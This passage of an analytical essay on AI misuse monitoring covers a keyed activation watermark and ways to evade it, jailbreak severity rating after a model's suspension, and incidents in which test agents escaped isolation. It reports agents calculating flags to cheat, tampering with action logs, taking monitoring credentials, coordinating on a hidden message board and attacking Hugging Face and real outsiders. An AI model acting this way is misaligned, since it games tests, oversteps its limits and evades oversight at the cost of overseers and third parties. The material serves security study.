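2. It collects harmful and harmless responses, and marks where the harmful content in each response begins.
3. It trains the base model further, so that the activations point towards *w* when the model writes something harmful and away from *w* otherwise.
4. It offers the trained model to customers, and flags a response if its activations point towards *w* strongly enough on average.

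The detector measures how closely an activation list *h* follows *w* by the cosine of the angle between them:

c = (h · w) / (|h| |w|)

The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each token, the training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

- KL − λrc, if the response is harmful
- KL + λrc, if it is harmless

KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the base model's, so this term discourages changes that aren't necessary for the watermark. The number λ sets the watermark's strength. The weight *r* rises from 0 at the marked token to 1 at the end of the response, because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on.

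Practising on the base model does not reveal *w*, because the company draws *w* at random and trains it in afterwards. An attacker can train a surrogate the same way with their own key, *k′*, but its signal will lie in a different direction. Two random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly at right angles. With 4,096 activations, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Guessing *k* won't work either if the company chooses it from enough possibilities, because the attacker can't check a guess.

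Evading this monitor is easier than finding a cipher's key, because the attacker only needs a harmful answer that the detector misses, and some answers escape under every key. The model is trained to produce the signal when it recognises harmful content. If an odd phrasing keeps it from recognising the content, the signal will be weak whichever direction the company drew. Aremu and colleagues found that some of the evasion carries over from one key to another, and they attribute this to such responses. They offer no proof of security, so nobody can calculate the watermark's work factor, which is the effort needed to break it.

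### How well it detects misuse

Aremu and colleagues tested the watermark mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. They compared it with two open guard models, which are separate models that classify text, and with a probe that reads activations but has no key. They set each monitor's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed:

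| Source of the harmful responses | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Activation probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test collection | 33% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| Encodings and misspellings | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Stories within stories | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Translations into other languages | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| Automatically improved prefixes | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |

The watermark did better than both guard models on all four kinds of jailbreak, but did no better than either on the ordinary collection. The keyless probe beat it in two of the five tests. The numbers also vary within the paper. The table implies a recall of 33% on stories within stories, but elsewhere the paper gives 21%.

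None of this tests the key, because these attackers ignored the monitor. For instance, the program that improved the prefixes kept those that an AI judge rated most harmful, whether or not the monitor flagged them. The revised paper labels tests with these jailbreaks as non-adaptive.

Aremu and colleagues tested the key by collecting prompts that drew harmful answers and evaded the detector under one key, then trying them under other keys. Evasion fell but did not disappear. According to the revised paper, adaptive attackers without the key evaded the watermark 37% of the time at a 1% false positive rate, and the other monitors 79% to 93% of the time. The 37% is lower than some non-adaptive results in the table, so the adaptive and non-adaptive experiments are probably not comparable. The gap between the watermark and the other monitors within the adaptive test is the better evidence that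 the key helps.

Attacks prepared on a different base model, Mistral-7B, succeeded only 0.2% to 13% of the time, but the attacker in the threat model knows the right base model and has no reason to prepare attacks on another.

A false positive rate of 1% would be too high for many services, and is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged. Aremu and colleagues report results at a much stricter threshold only for a narrower task. They taught a model secrets about 20 invented people, gave each person a separate watermark direction, and tested whether the detector flagged the model when it revealed a secret. It caught about 80% of the attempts, with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless requests. A company could perhaps protect a short list of known dangerous facts this way, but "help with a biological weapon" is much harder to define.

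The watermark needs no second model, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer. It does cost some quality, because the company has to change the main model:

| Benchmark | Base model | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 22.4% | 19.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 64.8% | 64.2% |
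| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.8% | 44.2% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 53.8% | 54.8% |

Aremu and colleagues call this a favourable trade-off. But the drop on school mathematics means almost 50% more wrong answers, and every customer would get the weaker model, including the vast majority who never ask about weapons. On a model twice the size, the score for following instructions fell by only half a percentage point, but Aremu and colleagues do not report mathematics results for that model.

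### Choosing a classifier at random

An earlier defense that also relies on a small secret is to train several classifiers and pick one at random for each message, so that the attacker does not know which one they have to fool. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) works out when this helps.

They first showed that if a company can efficiently learn a single classifier from labelled examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from its verdicts, because those verdicts are labelled examples too. Lowd and Meek had already shown how to copy linear filters. The new result covers every kind of classifier that a company can efficiently train, provided the attacker sees enough verdicts on typical inputs.

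Now suppose the company has two classifiers, which disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and it uses one of them with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. Even with unlimited data, the attacker's best copy will be wrong on a share of inputs equal to

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

This is largest when the company tosses a fair coin. A fair coin is also the best choice against a targeted attacker, who looks for a particular input that gets through. If the attacker prepares an input that fools one classifier, it always succeeds when the company happens to use that one, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ when the company uses the other. Overall, the attack works with probability

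½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2

The gain therefore depends on how much the classifiers disagree, and two accurate classifiers cannot disagree much. If each is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, and the attack still works at least 95% of the time. To bring that down to 80%, the company would need classifiers that are each wrong on about 20% of ordinary inputs, which Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend. They found that against indiscriminate attacks, such as most spam, a company should usually skip the coin flip and use its more accurate classifier. An attacker who finds an input that fools both classifiers succeeds every time.

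Drawing new randomness for each attempt leaves no key to steal, but it also gives the attacker a new chance each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences against white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible. They report that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure, and that removing it makes a defence easier to evaluate without making a truly robust one less effective.

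Attackers can also overcome the randomness by repeating their probes. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested a randomised classifier on five datasets. Randomness reduced a naive attacker's success by about 23% on average. When the attacker sent each probe five times and trusted only those that the classifier accepted every time, the difference from an ordinary classifier shrank to about 5%.

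The watermark avoids this weakness because the company draws its direction once, before training, and keeps it, so scoring the same response again gives the same result. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) combined randomness during training, which works like a key, with randomness during use, which does not, and reported better robustness on spam and intrusion data.

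### Keeping some features in reserve

Sethi and colleagues preferred to hide information from the attacker altogether. They trained the public classifier on a random half of the features and reserved the other half for later use. The public classifier does not use the hidden features, so the attacker cannot learn how they matter even by probing it indefinitely.

The price was modest. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.4% on phishing pages and by 2.0 and 4.6 percentage points on two sets of handwritten digits. It stayed at 100% on the other two sets. The attacks still fooled the public classifier 99% of the time, so hiding the features did nothing to keep attackers out. But classifiers trained on the hidden features saw through many of the same attacks:

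| Data | Attacks that fooled the public classifier | Attacks that fooled a classifier on the hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial test data | 99% | 67% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 99% | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 99% | 47% |
| Handwritten digits (two sets) | 99% | 32% |

The company gains a chance to notice the attack, and information it can use to train a replacement. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) presents a complete monitor based on this idea. One classifier responds to the public, while a second runs out of view and uses the hidden features. If the public classifier accepts an input that the second one flags, the input may be part of an attack. Apple's secret second hash was also out of the attacker's reach, though Apple meant it to prevent false accusations.

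Sethi and colleagues say their method does not violate Kerckhoffs's principle, since the attacker knows about all the features and is wrong only about which ones matter. I find this unconvincing. Someone who knows the method will expect hidden features and can learn which features distinguish phishing pages from honest ones by collecting examples of both. The key is the division of the phishing data's 46 features into equal halves for public and private use. There are about eight trillion possible divisions, but the attacker doesn't have to guess the right one if they can make a page that looks honest in every respect. The watermark's key is stronger because nobody can infer it from public data.

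### What blocks and bans reveal

If the company blocks every answer that the watermark flags, the attacker can test jailbreaks on the service itself, because each refusal reveals a verdict under the real key. Suppose a jailbreak prepared on a surrogate has a 40% chance of evading the watermark. An attacker who can see the blocks can try one jailbreak after another, and needs two or three attempts on average.

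If the company doesn't block anything, the attacker gets all the answers but can't tell which of them raised a flag. An attacker who needs ten answers and uses a different jailbreak for each has about one chance in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰) of finishing unnoticed, if the jailbreaks evade the watermark independently. If a single jailbreak works for all ten questions and is flagged either every time or never, the chance is 40%. The actual chance will be somewhere between these two, as it was for Redwood Research's monitors.

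The drawback is that the company delivers answers its own monitor has flagged as harmful. This may be acceptable when an attacker needs help for weeks and reviewers can step in after the first few answers, but not when one answer could do great damage. A company can block the worst requests with an ordinary classifier and run the watermark silently behind it, much like the paired classifiers of 2018. Aremu and colleagues also want companies to use what the monitor finds to strengthen their models. That is sensible, but it requires care because each visible repair gives the attacker a hint about what the monitor caught.

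Bans reveal the monitor's verdicts more slowly. An attacker with 20 accounts can try a different jailbreak on each, wait, and keep the jailbreaks from the accounts that aren't banned. The company can make this less useful by changing the key more often than it bans people. If it changes the key every week and waits two weeks before each ban, the remaining accounts show only what evaded an old key. But the delay also gives the attacker two weeks of answers before the ban.

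Silence also affects honest users, who can't contest a judgement they don't know about. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden detectors risk becoming opaque surveillance, and say that a company needs rules on disclosure and due process for them.

### Stolen keys and new ones

A thief who gets the key can train the public base model with it and practise on a close copy of the real system. Aremu and colleagues tested a worst case in which attackers could check their prompts against the real detector and keep only those that passed, so by construction every prompt they kept evaded detection under that key. The company would probably not notice the theft, since the key may be a single number that an employee could write down.

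The trained model's weights must also stay secret. Someone who had them could estimate the watermark's direction without *k* by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless text. Aremu and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model. They recommend the method for open-weight models, but this makes sense only if a company starts from an open model, adds the watermark privately and runs the result on its own servers. A company with a secret base model gains less from the key, since attackers cannot build a faithful surrogate of its model anyway.

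Replacing the monitor's key is slower than replacing a cipher's key. The company has to retrain the main model, which took about four hours on one graphics card for the seven-billion-parameter model. If training time grows in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times larger would need about 400 hours on such a card. The company would then have to check that the new version still does mathematics, follows instructions and refuses what it should, and install it on every server. Aremu and colleagues did not test key changes.

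A new key would stop a thief from using the old one and would make what attackers learned from old bans less useful. It would do little against attackers who had practised only on surrogates that used different keys. Their jailbreaks never depended on the company's key, so each would be about as likely to work against the new key as against the old, and one that the monitor caught with the old key might now get through.

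## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks by severity

Aremu and colleagues count every harmful answer their monitor misses as an equal failure, but a government that learns of a working jailbreak has to decide how much that jailbreak matters. In June 2026, the US government acted on a report of a single jailbreak, and Anthropic had to withdraw its most capable public model for 19 days.

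### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model but that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, whose classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Only the safeguards therefore kept Fable 5's users from using the underlying model's full ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic says exceeds that of all but the most skilled human experts.

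Researchers at Amazon found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor, but according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), Amazon's engineers took the findings to the Commerce Department and not to Anthropic.

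On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from accessing either model. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organisations, which GovCon Wire, a trade publication, describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

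### Which attacker each side had in mind

The government's reasons are poorly documented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the dispute, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. The remarks quoted in the Miami Herald mention no particular attacker.

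The order applied to foreigners, so officials may have been thinking of hostile states or criminals abroad. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so the wording may reflect the powers officials had more than any threat model. The order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report concerned Fable 5. This suggests that officials were worried about the underlying model and took one bypass as a sign that the safeguards might not contain it. On that view, the attacker to fear is someone who starts with a small bypass and keeps widening it.

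Anthropic assumed an attacker who already has other tools. Such an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 if those tools give the same answers. Anthropic tested Amazon's examples on several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and reports that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

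This argument is good for the answers in the report, but weaker for what the same technique might have drawn out of Fable 5 on harder software, since the researchers may have tried it only on code with simple flaws. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe any tests on harder code.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's case also rested on how little the jailbreak unlocked. It distinguishes three kinds:

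- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that is probably harmless and that the classifiers block only as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic placed Amazon's technique in the first group. It said that the US government, AISI and others had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models because of them would halt essentially all new releases. AISI's red team had broken every model it tested, which supports the premise that all safeguards are vulnerable.

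The distinction works best for the bioweapon builder in Anthropic's 2025 standard, who needs dozens of answers, but a hacker may need far fewer. A single unknown flaw in widely used software can give attackers access to many computers, so a jailbreak that only helps find such flaws would be narrow but still very dangerous. Anthropic accepted this in July, when it drafted a severity scale that lets assessors raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it helps find such a flaw.

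It is also not clear that Amazon's bypass was entirely minor by Anthropic's own definitions. Along with the draft scale, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable's classifiers should tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
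| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Finding simple flaws is in the third category, but writing exploits is in the second, and Fable 5 had written an exploit as a demonstration. If every other model could write the same exploit, it probably gave attackers nothing new. Still, the classifiers appear to have let through a kind of output that Anthropic wants them to block.

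The table also shows how hard the classifiers' task is. Whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk depends on what other models can do, and the request does not contain that information. A programmer who asks for a code review may not know whether the code has a flaw, let alone how hard the flaw is to find.

### Outside opinions and an outside test

Most published comment agreed with Anthropic about the size of the problem or criticised how the government had acted. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor at most and the response outsized, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, questioned whether governments should intervene in releases at all, and said that if they do, companies need to know in advance what standard to meet.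 The article discloses a personal link to Amazon's board. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, saw an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards for many developers, supplied measurements. In July, it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

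| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The test supports Anthropic's claim that Fable's safeguards are hard to defeat across the board, at least with known techniques. But FAR.AI calls its method a floor, and the row for GPT-5.6 Sol shows why, since AISI had far more access and kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 until its launch. A zero in this table is therefore weak evidence that a skilled attacker with new ideas would fail. FAR.AI also published its results four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so they don't settle how strong the safeguards were on 12 June.

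### The added classifier

While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained another classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

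That fallback makes it hard to tell how much the classifier improved safety. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a user whose request is blocked may get much the same help from the older model. The classifier reduces the risk substantially only if the technique could have got better help from Fable 5, and Anthropic denies that it could.

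CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that its parent department had found inadequate, though it may have reached that view only after the order.

A block rate of 99% on a reported technique applies only to people who repeat that technique. An attacker who learns of the fix will try something else, so academic researchers test a defence against attackers who know how it works. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts with technique A and 60% of attempts with technique B, which nobody has reported. Testers who try only A will measure 99%, but attackers who try both will soon settle on B and succeed 40% of the time. The defence's strength against these attackers depends on the lowest block rate among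 the techniques they can find, which more tests of A won't reveal.

Amazon's technique is also unusually easy to vary. As Anthropic describes it, the user essentially asks the model to read some code and fix its flaws, as honest programmers do every day. Anthropic can catch more variations only by refusing more of those programmers' requests. It had already launched Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than any earlier model, so the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say by how much. If the rate rose by 0.1 percentage points on a service with ten million coding requests a day, the service would refuse 10,000 more requests a day.

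Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said it would try to separate misuse from legitimate requests more precisely in the following weeks.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Security teams have for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to help decide which software flaws to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* regards Anthropic's proposal as a sign that AI developers have reached the same conclusion as the people who manage software flaws.

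Anthropic published its draft in July and was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In autumn 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four dimensions, whose end points Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes as follows:

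| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it | It works, without a redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can carry out an automated attack with little effort |
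| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. The assessor adds the scores to get a final rating between low and critical. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor. Anthropic intends something like this in its draft, since each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

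Capability gain limits the final rating in both directions. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability is rated 0, however easy it is to use. The Forum stresses that a 0 means the developer should handle the jailbreak through its normal policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

The scale separates several things that people often combine when they call an attacker "skilled". In Anthropic's draft, capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of use concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak could help experienced hackers greatly but still require a talent for prompting. The scale also separates the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using it. This suits attacks like the one AISI published in February 2026, which was hard to develop but took little effort to use.

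The severity rating accounts for access in its discovery score. A jailbreak scores 0 if only a tester with a privileged account could have found it, and Anthropic's draft also gives a 0 to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Such a score is only as reliable as the secrecy behind it, and the assessor has to change it as soon as the technique leaks.

### Rating one jailbreak

Suppose a red team develops a prompt that gets a model to find difficult flaws in many kinds of web server software. No other available model can find these flaws. The team needed a privileged account and several weeks of computation, but a beginner can use the finished prompt. The model still refuses to write exploits. An assessor might reason as follows:

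1. **Capability gain: 2.** The attacker gets something that no existing tool provides. But without exploits, the model is less useful than it would be with no safeguards.
2. **Capability scope: 1.** The prompt works on many targets, so it deserves more than 0. It helps with only one kind of task, so it can't get a 3.
3. **Ease of deployment: 2.** A beginner can use the prompt but has to turn the flaw into an attack without the model's help.
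4. **Ease of discovery: 0.** An outsider would need the privileged access and the computing power.

Severity is 2 + 1 = 3 and likelihood is 2 + 0 = 2, which gives 5 points out of a possible 12. The scores of 1 and 2 are judgement calls, and another assessor could easily arrive at a total of 4 or 6.

The rating changes if someone posts the prompt online, and again if a free model learns to find the same flaws:

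| | When found | After publication | After other models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | not ranked |

Anthropic illustrates the last step with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would have a capability gain of 0 today.

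The rating of Amazon's bypass depends heavily on its score for capability gain. The technique was easy to use and is now public, so an assessor might give it 1 for scope, 2 for deployment and 3 for discovery. If the capability gain is 0, as Anthropic's tests imply, the bypass does not rank. If the gain is 1, the total is 7, though the low gain might limit the final rating. With a shared scale, the government and Anthropic would have known what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to test the bypass.

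### Criticism of the scale

Techzine complained that Anthropic was trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's version "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write it. The scale rates the products of the companies that wrote it, although Anthropic had invited other developers to contribute from the start and the Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 before then.

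Developers also do much of the rating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes from his experience as head of FAR.AI that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has responded to part of this problem by opening a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, starting to set up a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock, and promising to notify the government of significant findings. A researcher who disagrees with Anthropic's rating still has no one else to turn to except a government that may react as it did in June.

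Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by results such as unauthorised access and not by the jailbreak technique alone, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The same prompt can do much more damage when the model controls a company's systems than when it only writes text. The four dimensions also leave out detection. On a service that bans people quickly, a jailbreak that draws 500 flags before it works is less dangerous than one that draws none, but the two could get the same score.

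The moving baseline can also give developers less reason to fix jailbreaks. If Grok 4.5 gives the same help after a jailbreak that costs $58 to find, an assessor can argue that a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds nothing. That may be true, since an attacker will use whichever model is easiest. But if every developer reasons this way, the model with the weakest safeguards lowers the severity ratings of jailbreaks on all the others. Assessors could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with openly available tools, not with jailbroken competitors.

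## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: when the attacker is the AI agent under test

In the earlier cases the attackers were people, even when programs did most of the work. A company that runs AI agents also has to consider what the agents might attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

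OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. An outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

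### What OpenAI assumed about isolation

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. It proves that the attack worked by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how well a model can hack and what safeguards it will need. The company had switched off the classifiers that would normally block this kind of work, because they would have hidden the models' full ability.

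Without the classifiers, isolation was the main protection for everyone else. Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off computing environment without direct internet access. The agents could install software from a shared internal server, so they did not need to contact public websites. OpenAI intended this setup to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

OpenAI had enforced the agents' separation from the internet, though not well enough. Its network controls blocked at least one agent's direct attempt to get out, but agents then found previously unknown flaws in the shared server. The separation between agents was more assumed than enforced, because the ordinary permissions they needed to install software also let them leave notes for each other on the server.

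OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, running several models. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found the improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a small fraction of the total, but participation was over 90% among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

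### What the agents were looking for

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. The agents found a way to cheat on any task by calculating its flag. This took them less than four hours, according to a summary that Greenblatt (2026) published a day after the full report and under the same title.

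However, the agents did not simply submit the flags, because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer, the program that marks each attempt, would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' joint effort to understand and fool this scorer. The agents seemed to hope more for details of how it worked than for the answers to their tasks.

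OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents could already calculate the flags and many were confident their tasks had no legitimate solution. But Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so they may have misjudged some individual motives.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool. The calculated flags would have been enough to pass. The agents' uncertainty about the scorer did not stop them from attacking it, and it led them to attack another company for information. Swire's model of disclosure accounts for what an attacker learns about a defence, but not for the harm the attacker may do to others while trying to learn it.

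### The three conventions applied to an agent

**Access to the system.** An agent may know a good deal about its monitors before it starts, because companies and researchers publish descriptions of monitors and some of these may be in the next model's training data. The closest example from this incident is the ExploitGym paper, although it described a scorer, not a monitor, and gave the agents a wrong idea of the scorer OpenAI used. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of its human operators and part of the institute's research timeline, even though AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

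An agent may also be able to reach the systems that hold the monitor, which someone typing into a chatbot normally can't. On 19 July, in activity separate from the attack on Hugging Face, agents inside OpenAI's research infrastructure got into a store of passwords and keys that included credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. The tool was still working less than three hours earlier, when it raised an alert. But a threat model for agents can't assume the monitor is out of reach merely because it belongs to the developer. Someone has to check which machines the agent could reach from its container.

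**Automated attempts.** Agents work much faster than people, and a developer may run thousands of copies at once. If an escape requires getting past two independent controls, each of which fails once in a hundred attempts, a single agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. With 10,000 agents each trying once, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. The real figure could be much lower, because copies of the same model tend to try similar things. But if the copies can communicate, one success may let all of them escape.

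The message board mattered for the same reason. An agent's run ended once it submitted an answer, so it could not learn from the scorer's reaction. Without the board, each submission would have been a first attack in Swire's sense. The agents arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs ended, and other agents could then use it.

**The agents were indifferent to being noticed.** A ban may deter a person who needs an account, but an agent has no account or freedom to lose. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A few tried to recruit agents that had little of their working budget left.

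The agents did care about some kinds of detection. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. This is roughly what one would expect if training rewards a model for its score. The conventional assumption that an attacker does not mind being noticed therefore fits the agents' behaviour towards OpenAI's staff, but a penalty that lowered their score might lead them to hide more.

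### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's monitoring detected signs of trouble before the attack. On 27 June, a tool reported unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed some of the routes that the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluation only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report described several warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

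A more sensitive monitor would not have helped on 27 June. The existing one had raised an alert, and people had correctly identified its source but misjudged how serious it was. Detection helps only if it ends the attack, as with Redwood Research's monitors for human misusers.

### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident later that month, which occurred while AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

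AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools, so the agents had not escaped from anything. It had judged the risk of this setup acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The monitoring that caught the transfers was there to protect AISI's systems in general and had not been designed to watch an evaluation in progress.

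Anthropic has reported four incidents in which a configuration mistake connected Claude to the real internet during an evaluation. The outside partner that built the evaluations had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access.

### What OpenAI and AISI changed

Both organisations announced changes in August. Some of these enforce isolation, and others improve monitoring:

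| | Controls that enforce isolation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
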